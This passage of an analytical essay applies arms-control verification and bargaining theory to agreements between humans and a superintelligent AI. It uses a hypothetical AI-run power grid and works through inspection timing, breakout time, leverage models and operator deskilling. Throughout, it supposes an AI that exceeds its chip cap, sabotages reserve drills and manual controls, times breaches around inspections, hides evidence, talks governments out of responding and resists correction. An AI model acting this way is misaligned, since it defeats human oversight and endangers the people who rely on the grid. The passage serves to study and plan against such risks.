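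The required chance of detection is a separate choice from the threshold. Engineers can calculate the chance that a network of seismographs will detect a secret nuclear test of a given size, but Krass points out that they cannot calculate how high this chance should be. The monitoring country might want 90%, but a 30% chance might be enough to deter the other side from testing.

The legalistic school has a stronger case with a superintelligence than it had with the Soviet Union. Brown's double bind depends on small violations having small effects, but in the grid example each spoiled drill is a trivial breach, and seven of them leave the country unable to respond. A small breach may also be valuable evidence about the AI's goals. But a country that cut the power to its data centres over every clerical error would soon give up on the agreement, so it would do better to investigate small breaches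 and add them up.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The IAEA, the international agency that checks whether states are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, already adds up small breaches. It has set figures for both the size of a violation and the deadline for detecting it. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. For plutonium it is 8 kg, which allows for losses during manufacture. *Conversion time* is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

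| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times rest on pessimistic assumptions. The IAEA assumes that the state already has the necessary factories, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested every other part of the bomb. It does not count the time needed to transport the material or assemble the weapon. An agreement with an AI would need similarly pessimistic assumptions, because humans will seldom know how much the AI has prepared before a visible breach.

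*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an earlier edition of the glossary, under which the time to detect a diversion should roughly match the conversion time. The IAEA's traditional timeliness goals matched it only loosely. They were one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could therefore have the parts of a bomb about three weeks before the inspectors returned.

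The IAEA also distinguishes *abrupt* diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from *protracted* diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up to one. In the grid example, spoiling the drills is a protracted breach, and the significant quantity is seven spoiled drills. Because the AI needs eighteen months to spoil that many, an annual audit would be frequent enough to catch the breach in time, as long as the auditors could tell a spoiled drill from a genuine one.

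Inspectors may also tend to look in the wrong place. Krass describes an experiment in which students supervised two workers, one of whom they could watch closely while the other worked mostly unobserved. Both workers produced the same amount. When the students had to choose which worker to watch more carefully, almost all chose the one they had already been watching, apparently because they suspected that worker of performing only when observed. Inspectors who have spent years counting chips might likewise ask for more chip counts and never think to check the drills.

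### Breakout time in the Iran deal

Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries used a deadline of this kind to decide how much Iran had to give up. *Breakout time* is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped observing the limits. Before the deal, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. They wanted at least a year, and they got it by capping the number of centrifuges Iran could use to enrich uranium at about 5,000 and its stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kg.

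The negotiators needed the extra months because responding would be slow. If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, the deal allowed up to 24 days to settle the matter. If a country complained of a serious violation, the dispute procedure could take 35 days, and it would take another 30 days for United Nations sanctions to return. Those 65 days would use up most or all of a breakout time of two to three months, even if somebody noticed the violation on the first day. A breakout time of a year would leave time for the sanctions to have some effect or for governments to consider something stronger.

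An agreement can therefore allow time to respond either by speeding up the response or by slowing down the breach. Slowing the breach works only while the limits hold. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment far beyond the deal's limits, and by 2022 American officials put the breakout time at a few weeks or less. Breakout time also excludes the work of turning the uranium into a weapon, so a country that reaches that point still doesn't have a usable bomb. The negotiators chose this measure partly because inspectors can measure enriched uranium much more easily than they can observe warhead design.

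### Thirty-six days against sixty

The *time to irreversibility* is how long a breach takes, if humans do nothing, to reach the point of no return. The *response time* is how long humans take to discover the breach, establish who or what caused it, decide what to do and make their response take effect. The arms control standard then becomes an inequality:

detection + attribution + decision + effective response < time to irreversibility

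Suppose in the country with the AI-run grid, the AI starts running 50,000 chips more than its cap allows and uses them to write new control software for the substations. It installs the software in one substation after another, removing the manual controls that the human reserve relies on. On day 60 the last important substation loses its manual controls, and the reserve can no longer run the grid. The 60 days and all the times below are assumptions, and for now the 60 days are treated as known.

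| Step | What humans do | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Inspectors count more chips than the records show | 10 |
| Attribution | Engineers rule out an error and find out what the chips are doing | 5 |
| Decision | The government agrees to take over the grid | 7 |
| Effective response | The reserve assembles, restores the manual controls, takes over the grid and cuts power to the data centres | 14 |
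| **Total** | | **36** |

The country has 24 days to spare. A response must have taken effect by day 60, so the last day on which humans can usefully start it is day 46, which is the point of no return on the strict definition. Humans are ready to start on day 22, and the margin is the same whether it is measured when the response starts or when it takes effect.

But the ten days for detection are optimistic. An AI that plans well would begin its breach just after a monthly inspection. Detection then takes 30 days and the whole response takes 56, which leaves a margin of only four days. If the government needs twelve days to decide instead of seven, it acts too late.

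Attribution can take longer than five days because the same evidence may fit more than one explanation. Krass discusses a scheme in which a state moves a limited number of missiles among a larger number of shelters and opens some shelters at random for satellites to photograph. Under ordinary statistical tests, the same photographs can support both the belief that the state is complying and the belief that it is cheating. An AI could exploit this ambiguity by making a breach look like a clerical error.

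### What happens after detection

The sum also assumes that humans will respond at all. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND study, Iklé (1960) concluded that the risk of detection would probably not deter a state from cheating unless the state expected the consequences to outweigh its gains. His 1961 article on the same question was titled *After Detection – What?*

If a violator gains G when it escapes detection and loses L when it is caught, and the chance of detection is p, it can expect to lose by cheating only if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × G. With a 30% chance of detection, the loss has to be more than about 2.3 times the gain, while with a 90% chance, a loss of an eighth of the gain is enough. But if nobody responds to a detected violation, L is zero, and even perfect monitoring won't deter cheating.

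Iklé examined four possible consequences. World opinion might turn against the violator, and the injured country might react politically. It might also take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, for example by building the weapons it had given up, or it might go beyond restoration. World opinion may matter little to an AI. Restoration matters most in the grid example, where it means going back to a grid run by people.

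Later experience supports Iklé's concern. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, separates three questions: whether monitors can detect an illegal activity, who decides that it is illegal, and how to respond. Ifft considers the first largely technical and the others largely political, and thinks response has probably been the weakest part of verification, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. Detection has also failed: a dissident group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's undeclared enrichment, and the world learned of illegal Soviet anthrax production after a leak killed people living nearby.

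The Soviet Union's radar near Krasnoyarsk, which violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, shows how slow the later steps can be. According to Dewey, American intelligence missed it for about 18 months because it did not know to look there. After discovering the radar in 1983, the United States raised the matter in the commission that the two countries had set up for complaints, with little result. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. Yet throughout those years the United States could have retaliated against any attack, so it could tolerate the delay.

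### When the breach removes the response

SALT and the INF Treaty were forgiving in this way because neither side's ability to respond depended much on the other side's compliance. In his speech defending the INF Treaty, Nitze pointed out that about 4,000 nuclear warheads would remain in Europe to deter a Soviet attack after the missiles were gone. If the Soviets had secretly kept some of their missiles, those warheads would still have been there when the Americans found out.

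The reserve in the grid example has no such protection, because the breach is an attack on the reserve itself. If the response always took 14 days, the government could decide as late as day 46. But suppose each day of the breach adds half a day to the response, because the reserve has more manual controls to restore before it can safely take over the grid. If the government is ready on day 22, the response takes 14 + 11 = 25 days and is complete on day 47. In the worst case, where the breach begins just after inspectors leave, the government is ready on day 42. The response then takes 14 + 21 = 35 days and is not complete until day 77, whereas a 14-day response would have been complete four days before the limit.

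Under this assumption, the government has to decide by day 30. Attribution and decision together take 12 days, so the inspectors have to visit every 18 days rather than every 30. The extra visits are necessary because the response gets weaker while humans are still working out what has happened.

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons are a closer precedent than SALT. A state that violates an agreement by building its first bomb makes any military response much more dangerous, so the violation removes part of the response. That is one reason the negotiators with Iran cared so much about a deadline that fell before Iran had a bomb. But powers responding to a new nuclear state would keep their own arsenals and could still try to deter it from using its weapon. The country with the AI-run grid has no comparable fallback once it can no longer do without the AI.

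A superintelligence might also interfere with all four steps at once. States already do some of this. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes false records, dummy fuel assemblies and nuclear material borrowed from another site during an inspection. An AI that runs 20 data centres could move work away from each one before the inspectors arrive, unless they visit all of them on the same day. And because it runs the chip plants, the chip count may have been wrong from the start. In Dewey's example, the Americans estimate that the Soviets have 440 missile launchers when they might have 800. The Soviets could accept the estimate, promise to halve that number and still have 400 or more.

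Besides hiding a violation, the AI could try to talk the government out of responding. Krass recalls that Stalin was so sure of his pact with Hitler that he ignored obvious signs of the German invasion in 1941. Hitler benefited from this without being a superhuman persuader. A superintelligence that kept a government hesitating would not need to hide the chips. The metaphysical school's suspicion therefore seems more reasonable here than it did in the Cold War. It still can't serve as a standard, since no inspection would satisfy it, but it is a reason not to trust a margin of four days.

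Some breaches leave no time to respond. If an AI could disable the reserve's equipment in an hour, better inspections would not help, because no government can detect a breach, attribute it, decide what to do and act within an hour. The country would instead have to make a breach take longer to become irreversible, as the negotiators did with Iran. It could, for instance, give the reserve controls that the AI cannot reach.

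### What present arrangements lack

No government has a response plan for a broken agreement with an AI, but some have begun to think about emergencies in which people lose control of one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND, found gaps at every step. Detection relied on pre-release tests and companies' own monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Governments and companies had no common framework for analysing such incidents and did not agree on which warning signs mattered most.

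The most serious gap for the response-time condition was the lack of a clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, nobody can estimate how long a decision will take, because officials first have to argue about whether there is an emergency. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. A reserve that weakens between inspections poses the same problem.

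They recommend that developers set escalation procedures in advance and practise them, and that governments consider making incident reporting compulsory. In the grid example, parliament could pass a law that orders the reserve to take over whenever engineers confirm that the AI has deliberately exceeded its cap. If this cut the decision from seven days to one, inspections every 24 days would be enough, instead of every 18. But the country would have committed itself to a dangerous operation based on five days of engineering work, and an AI that knew the rule could stage a false alarm to discredit it.

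## When the AI no longer has a reason to keep its word

A response that comes in time still has to change what the AI does. In the grid example, the AI gives up its 50,000 extra chips to get the power back at two data centres because those sites provide a tenth of its computing, while the chips add only a twentieth. If the AI could run both sites on its own generators, the same response on the same day would achieve nothing.

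An AI that cares nothing for humans keeps a term of an agreement only while humans have enough leverage. All the more specific ways of reaching a point of no return involve humans losing that leverage. Whether humans can do without the AI, who holds the infrastructure and whether the AI can copy itself all affect what humans can withhold from the AI or inflict on it.

### Why a party that is growing stronger cannot make a believable promise

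Political scientists ran into this problem when they tried to explain war. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off. Sometimes the two sides fail to agree on one because they misjudge each other's strength. But even when they judge it perfectly, they can fail because of a *commitment problem*, in which one side would later have a reason to break the bargain and nobody could hold it to its word.

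In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon used two gunslingers to illustrate why a promise of peace can be impossible to trust. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Expecting to meet again doesn't solve this, because a dead gunslinger cannot punish the one who broke the promise. States face the same problem when striking first improves their chances of winning. An AI that could disable the reserve's equipment in an hour would have this kind of first-strike advantage, and a government that knew it would be tempted to shut the AI down first.

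In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, can make bargaining fail in three situations that Fearon had treated separately. In the first, a declining state attacks a rising one. In the second, a state strikes first to gain an advantage. In the third, two states dispute something that itself confers power, such as high ground on a border.

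In a hypothetical example, humans and an AI are dividing an economy's output over ten years, and a conflict would permanently destroy a fifth of that output. Humans would have a 0.7 probability of winning a conflict this year, but only 0.1 from next year on.

- If humans fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of a normal year's output each year, or 5.6 over the ten years. The AI can expect 2.4.
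- If the AI kept a promise to give humans 60% every year, humans would have 6 and the AI 4, so both would prefer this to fighting.
- From the second year, however, the AI could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year from a fight, so it would not settle for less. Humans could get at most 0.28 a year.

Even if the AI handed over everything it produced in the first year, humans would get at most 1 + 9 × 0.28 = 3.52. They do better by fighting immediately, even though both sides know of an agreement they would prefer to fighting.

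Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects shifts in the balance of power to be unusually large and fast with AI, because its abilities can improve in sudden jumps and it may help to improve itself. Gradual shifts leave more room for bargaining. Some terms would also shift the balance as soon as the parties agreed to them. For example, accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI, while gaining a right to improve itself would strengthen it. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either term, since even a limited concession would shift some power.

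Goldstein confines this analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power. A vastly stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting, so it has no more need to bargain than people have with ants. A model of what happens as an AI approaches that extreme must allow its dependence on humans to fall to zero.

### What humans can withhold and what they can inflict

Mohseni has built such a model to study when a peaceful bargain would leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI. It does not address the chance of war. Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, with humans getting a share x and the AI getting the rest. The outcome depends on four quantities.

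- **θ** (theta) is the AI's *independence*, the fraction of its full output that it could produce with no human contribution. At 0 it can produce nothing without humans, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.
- **γ** (gamma) is the harm humans can do to the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output.
- **x_h** is the share that leaves humans exactly as well off as before AI. It falls as AI makes resources more productive in human hands. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, it is 1 divided by the rise in productivity, so a fivefold rise makes x_h 0.2.
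- **x̄** is the share needed to sustain human workers and institutions. If humans get less than this, the AI loses the benefit of their work. Here we assume that x̄ is no larger than x_h.

Consider an AI that doesn't care about humans. If it cooperates and gives them a share x, it keeps 1 − x of its full output. If bargaining fails, it can produce only θ, and humans destroy γ of that, so it has θ − γ. It cooperates only if 1 − x is larger than θ − γ, which means that the most it will give up is 1 − θ + γ. Humans need more than x_h to be better off than before. A bargain that suits both is therefore possible only if

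x_h < 1 − θ + γ

The right-hand side is the humans' total leverage. They can withhold 1 − θ by no longer cooperating, and they can destroy γ. The formula assumes that γ is no larger than θ, since humans cannot destroy more than the AI could make alone.

The table applies the condition to assumed values of θ and γ, with x_h at 0.2.

| Independence (θ) | Harm humans can inflict (γ) | Total leverage (1 − θ + γ) | More than the 0.2 humans need? |
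|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 | No |
| 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | No |

If humans cannot harm the AI, exchange protects them only while the AI's independence (θ) is below 0.8. If the AI is fully independent, humans have nothing to withhold, so the harm they can inflict (γ) must exceed 0.2 to protect them.

Raw capability does not appear in the condition because an AI that is a thousand times as productive gains a thousand times as much from both cooperating and going it alone. Capability matters in the model because Mohseni assumes that a more capable AI needs humans less and that the harm they can do becomes small relative to its output. He does not derive either assumption, and he allows that new kinds of work for humans might keep appearing, in which case the AI might continue to depend on them. The model contains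 no data about real systems, so it shows what follows if leverage shrinks but not how fast it will shrink.

Having enough leverage also doesn't guarantee humans a good bargain. An AI with far more bargaining power, perhaps because it is more patient or acts faster, can push humans down towards what they would have if talks broke down. If a breakdown would leave humans with half of what they had before AI, such an AI can offer them barely more than half, as long as that is enough to keep them working. In Mohseni's illustrative scenario, exchange stops protecting humans when θ is about 0.34, although a suitable bargain remains possible until θ reaches 0.67.

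### Crossing the line without a breach

In the table's fourth row, the AI is fully independent, but humans can still destroy 0.3 of its output. Suppose its capability then doubles while the damage humans can do stays the same. That damage is now 0.15 of its output, less than the 0.2 humans need for enough leverage. The AI has not broken any term, and its improvement may even be what humans hoped for when they signed the agreement.

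Permitted growth could have the same effect in the country with the AI-run grid. The agreement caps the number of chips but not what the AI can do with each one. The AI is also allowed to build robots that replace the people in the chip plants, which raises θ, or to install generators at its registered data centres, which lowers γ. An inspector who looked only for violations would have nothing to report.

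The AI can grow without reducing human leverage. If the reserve can cut power to six of the twenty data centres, and better software doubles the output of all twenty, the cut still removes 30% of the AI's output. γ falls when the AI grows in places or ways that the response cannot reach, so an agreement needs to limit that kind of growth more than growth in general.

Growth can also make it possible to satisfy humans with fewer resources. If the same doubling made resources twice as productive for humans, x_h would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and a γ of 0.15 would be enough again. Mohseni doubts that this can continue indefinitely. People need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only up to a point, whereas an AI with an open-ended goal can use any resources it gets.

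Mohseni measures welfare against a baseline, life before AI, and does not measure whether humans could enforce a particular agreement. We can adapt the same inequality to that question. An AI that cares nothing for humans will keep a set of terms only while what it gives up under them is less than the total leverage. In the grid example, the AI may use a tenth of the chips for its own purposes, so if chips stand for resources, it gives up nine tenths. On the day of signing, the reserve can shut down every data centre, which would leave the AI with nothing. Total leverage is then 1, so the AI does better to accept its tenth.

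Once humans' leverage falls below 0.9, the AI would do better in a confrontation than under the terms. Humans could then no longer enforce the original agreement. They may still have far more than the 0.2 that keeps them as well off as before AI, so they could make a new agreement and live well under it. The more the terms favour humans, the sooner the AI loses its reason to keep to them. However, an AI that cared about humans might keep them far better off than before AI, long after they had lost every means of enforcement.

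### Halting the transition, and who is able to

Humans could respond by stopping the AI's growth while they still can. In a two-period version of Mohseni's model, they can halt the transition to a more independent AI and keep the present bargain, or let the AI grow and bargain again later. They halt if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off. Halting is often wasteful, because the extra output from growth could have made both sides better off under some division.

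If the AI could make a binding commitment in the first period to give humans a share in the second, humans would never halt wastefully. But the commitment would have to hold even when the AI can outthink the people enforcing it, and its terms will reflect the balance of power when they are set. Mohseni therefore recommends building such commitment devices early and monitoring how much AI systems still depend on humans for labour, chips and electricity. Capability alone is a poor trigger for a halt, partly because an AI that expected a halt would have a reason to hide its abilities.

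Humans can halt wastefully more often when an AI cares moderately about them than when it doesn't care at all. Mohseni measures an AI's alignment on a scale from 0, where it gives humans resources only as payment, to 1, where it cares only about their welfare. In one example, humans halt wastefully in 65% of later situations at an alignment of 0, 86% at 0.8, 43% at 0.99 and none at 0.998 or above. The rate is higher at 0.8 than at 0 because a fairly caring AI gives humans a better present bargain, so they have more to lose by moving on. The percentages cover only the situations Mohseni chose to compute, so they are not forecasts, and the alignment figures depend on the units in which he measures each side's welfare.

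A halt also requires someone who can impose it. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until the chosen supplier gets no more than it would have had without an agreement, however badly the AI needs the input. Suppose the AI in the grid example depends on new chips from one country, but a neighbouring country has equally good plants. If the first country threatens to withhold chips, the AI moves its orders to the second. Leverage requires control of a *chokepoint*, something the AI cannot get elsewhere, so the two countries would have it only if they acted together.

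Those people may not use it for everyone's benefit. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays above its pre-AI standard of living, without any goodwill from the AI, until θ reaches 0.92. The rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 to do the same when θ is only 0.5. Much of the gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power and would suffer more in a conflict. Still, the example is a warning to a government that signs an agreement on behalf of its people while a private company owns the chokepoint.

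### Legal rights and repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein hope to give the AI a lasting reason to keep the peace. They argue that humans and a misaligned AI will by default each try to disable the other. Humans want to switch off a system that uses resources for unwanted goals, the AI expects this and resists, and its resistance gives humans another reason to act quickly. Threatening to punish the AI for harming people does little to deter it, since it already expects humans to try to switch it off. A right not to be switched off would not solve the problem either, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it.

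They propose instead to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Each trade would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would gain from it. Over time, these gains could add up to much more than either side could win by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein can avoid the problem of the gunslingers because a trader who kills the other party loses a customer, whereas a gunslinger gains from a rival's death. Suppose an attack would bring an AI a one-time net gain of 50, while trade with humans brings it 4 a year. An AI that looks twenty years ahead and weights every year equally expects 80 from trade, so it keeps trading. If human goods and services become worth only 1 a year to it, trade brings 20 and the AI gains more by attacking. These figures are assumed, but any version of the argument requires humans to keep supplying something the AI values.

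Salib and Goldstein dispute the premise that AIs will soon have little use for humans, who may remain better at some valuable tasks. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni discusses, adds the argument from *comparative advantage*. Even if AI is better at everything, its supply is limited, so it may make sense to use it for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. Smith notes that this may not hold if energy can be turned into more computing, because it could then be advantageous to starve humans and use their energy for AI.

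Mohseni accepts that comparative advantage would keep θ below 1, but argues that this isn't enough. If humans contribute 5% of the AI's full output and have no way to harm it, it will give them at most 5% of the resources, which is less than the 20% they need. As θ approaches 1, the gains from trade disappear, and so does the AI's reason not to attack. American horses and mules did useful work for centuries, but their numbers fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles took over that work.

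Salib and Goldstein aim their proposal at AIs of moderate power, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Trade could still make people safer until AIs stop needing them. For laws to hold after that, something has to enforce them against the AI. Mohseni argues that the enforcer would have to be either another AI, which would itself need to care about humans, or a constraint inside the AI, which is a form of alignment.

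### Why a selfish AI might hold back

An AI that humans cannot punish may have reasons for restraint besides the risk of losing those humans to a rival. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips and needs the zinc that humans own, then removes the humans' protections one at a time.

If humans can punish theft, and would rather do so than tolerate it, the AI trades. If they can only leave, it takes as much as it can without driving them away. If they can neither punish it nor leave, it may still leave them enough to keep producing, because ruined people would produce little for it to take. Economists have used this reasoning to explain why a secure dictator may tax a population from which a passing bandit would take everything.

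Thompson states the choice between taxing and taking everything as an inequality. The AI gets S in the first year if it takes everything, and s in every later year, because people then produce less. If it taxes, it gets T every year. Its patience, δ (delta), is the value it puts on a gain next year relative to the same gain now. It taxes if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

With assumed values of S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the superintelligence taxes if its discount factor δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be far more patient than that, since a digital system can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

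In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take from humans, so it has no stake in what they produce later. Humans can respond by producing only what they need to survive. Because the AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has made, it will pay in advance if it is patient enough. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient.

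This argument is about whether the AI would ruin humans, not whether it would keep its word. Thompson acknowledges that it also applies to a slave-owner who feeds and educates slaves because they then produce more. An AI that taxes a trapped population can set whatever tax it chooses, and people cannot make it return to an earlier agreement. They have passed the point of no return, even if the tax is moderate. If people can move away or refuse to produce, however, they have leverage over the AI.

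All of Thompson's mechanisms also require the AI to want something that humans produce. Suppose it learns to run the zinc mines with fewer people, so that taking everything no longer reduces later output by much. If s rises from 2 to 5.5, the AI will tax humans rather than take everything only if its patience, δ, is at least about 0.89. Once s reaches T, which is 6 here, the AI gains nothing by leaving humans enough to keep producing, so it will take everything however patient it is. Thompson's result therefore depends on s staying below T, which is plausible only while the AI needs human workers. Competition between AIs also offers limited protection, because in Mohseni's model it can never raise the human share above 1 − θ.

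### An AI that needs nothing from humans

Thompson thinks that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, though it might harm people as a side effect of its work. He suggests that humans could pay it to do less harm, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that wants nothing they have.

In a 2024 essay on granting AIs freedom, Matthew Barnett made a more general case for optimism. As Mohseni summarises it, an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. On this argument, humans may run out of leverage, but they need not lose anything as a result. Mohseni agrees that if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything humans have, humans keep their pre-AI standard of living even when bargaining fails.

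They disagree about the AI's goals. An AI with an open-ended goal can always use more land, energy and materials, and it could price humans out of them without any violence. If its goal is limited, Barnett's case is much stronger. Mohseni ran his model with many combinations of parameters and looked at those in which the AI was highly independent, had most of the bargaining power and could do humans great harm. In these cases, the median alignment needed to keep humans above their baseline was 0.98 if the AI's appetite grew with its capability and 0.51 if it did not, and nobody knows which assumption will fit a superintelligence.

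Even an AI with a limited goal may refuse to let humans enforce an agreement. Mohseni grants Barnett's point for humans who want only goods and services, but people may also want to be able to correct the AI when it goes wrong. Correction could stop the AI from pursuing its goal, so it has a reason to resist, and that reason is stronger when correction works better. In the grid example, an AI willing to leave the country its hospitals, farms and ports might still make sure the reserve could never take back the grid.

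### Whether a promise could outlast the leverage behind it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, in the essay on promises from *If Anyone Builds It*, argue that an AI's promises to humans would not hold once it became a superintelligence. Like Mohseni, they expect humans to lose the power to punish it. They also argue that honour would not make it keep its word without that threat.

Yudkowsky and Soares see human honour as an evolutionary shortcut. Keeping promises was useful because people expected to deal with each other again. It was easier for evolution to give people a general dislike of cheating than an exact sense of when cheating would benefit them, so some people keep promises even when they gain nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for training to produce the same shortcut in an AI, which could protect its reputation for as long as that was useful and then stop.

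Humans' loss of leverage over an AI is like the last round of a repeated game. Two players who expect to meet again may cooperate because each can punish the other next time. If both know that a round is the last, neither has this reason to cooperate in it. People rarely know that they are in the last round, but an AI that has just become too strong for anyone to punish can be fairly sure of it.

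Game theory offers a way for promises to bind without punishment. Researchers at MIRI wrote programs that could read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two versions of FairBot cooperate, even if their code is quite different. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore allow that deals could bind if humans learned to read an AI's future decisions. The AI could offer humans tools for doing so, but humans would have no way to tell whether the tools were genuine.

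In their essay, they predict that the AI will break its promises, and they also claim that humans have no good grounds for expecting it to keep them. The prediction relies on an analogy with evolution and on a view of what training produces, which no experiment on a superintelligence has tested. They concede that weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable people may keep deals, but expect this to fail as the AIs become much more capable. The second claim needs less support, because it holds as long as humans cannot tell a lasting commitment from a temporary one. That alone makes a bare promise a poor substitute for leverage. In the grid example, an AI that no threat could deter any more might keep to its chip cap for decades, but the monthly counts would look the same whether it was honouring its word or had no use for more chips yet.

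## Losing the human ability to do without the AI

Even if an AI honours its chip cap for decades and does nothing to weaken the country, the country may lose its means of enforcement if its people can no longer run the grid without the AI. Humans' *fallback capability* is the people, skills, equipment and institutions that would let them run an essential service without the AI. They can lose it through neglect, whatever the AI's goals are.

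People lose skills they don't use. Experienced staff retire without having written down everything they know, and employers stop training replacements they have no work for. Eventually an institution's instructions no longer match its equipment, and nobody in office remembers why the budget included a reserve. A pilot who is out of practice may need only a few weeks to recover, but an organisation whose last expert has died may have to work everything out again from scratch.

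Losing a capability is irreversible in practice when rebuilding it would take longer than the population can cope without the service. People can manage without electricity for days and without correct tax accounts for months. The time they can cope may also shrink. For example, a hospital that hasn't had a power cut in twenty years has little reason to maintain its generator.

### Five years of retirements

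Suppose 2,000 of the 3,000 people in the country's reserve are qualified operators on the day of signing, and running the grid by hand takes at least 900 of them. Each year 15% of the operators retire, move away or forget too much to be useful. The government replaces them with recruits who have only ever seen the AI run the grid, and two days of drills every three months are not enough to qualify them. All these figures are assumptions.

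After t years, 2,000 × 0.85^t operators remain, which is 1,044 after four years and 887 after five. The reserve therefore falls below 900 shortly before the fifth anniversary. Both sides have kept every term. The AI has stayed under its cap and has not interfered with the drills, which 3,000 people still attend.

The longer the government waits, the longer rebuilding takes, because operators have to teach the recruits. Suppose a course lasts a year and every two operators can teach one recruit at a time. The number of operators then grows by 35% a year, because new recruits add 50% and departures remove 15%.

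| Years without new operators | Operators left | Years of training to get back to 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 887 | 1 |
| 10 | 394 | 3 |
| 15 | 175 | 6 |
| 20 | 78 | 9 |

The hospitals' emergency fuel lasts six days, so in a confrontation even one year is far too long. The country therefore passes its point of no return in the fifth year, although no dispute has begun. It can still train new operators while the AI keeps the power on, but its recovery then depends on the AI's cooperation. Training 300 people a year from the start would have kept the number of operators at 2,000.

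### How quickly experts get worse

The 15% is invented, and research on *deskilling*, the loss of skill through reliance on automation, has not yet produced a real figure. The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. The clinics had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it in only some examinations. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the AI. Allowing for chance, the fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage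 points.

The doctors may have lost some skill, but the drop has other possible explanations. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, and the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. Because Poland had suspended its screening programme, the clinics took more people from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, so haste may account for part of the drop. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which collects the published criticisms, describes this as hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

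A newer trial in Norway found no lasting effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three periods. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, but after giving it up they did no better or worse than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

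Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was real but temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The trial could have missed a modest loss, since its results for the experienced doctors are consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. These doctors also kept practising most of their job, because they still steered the camera, examined the bowel and decided what to remove. Operators whose grid an AI runs would practise only during drills.

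Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because automation does much of their flying. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747 simulator, with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well, even those who seldom did. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats this difference between manual and cognitive skills as the best-established pattern of skill loss under automation.

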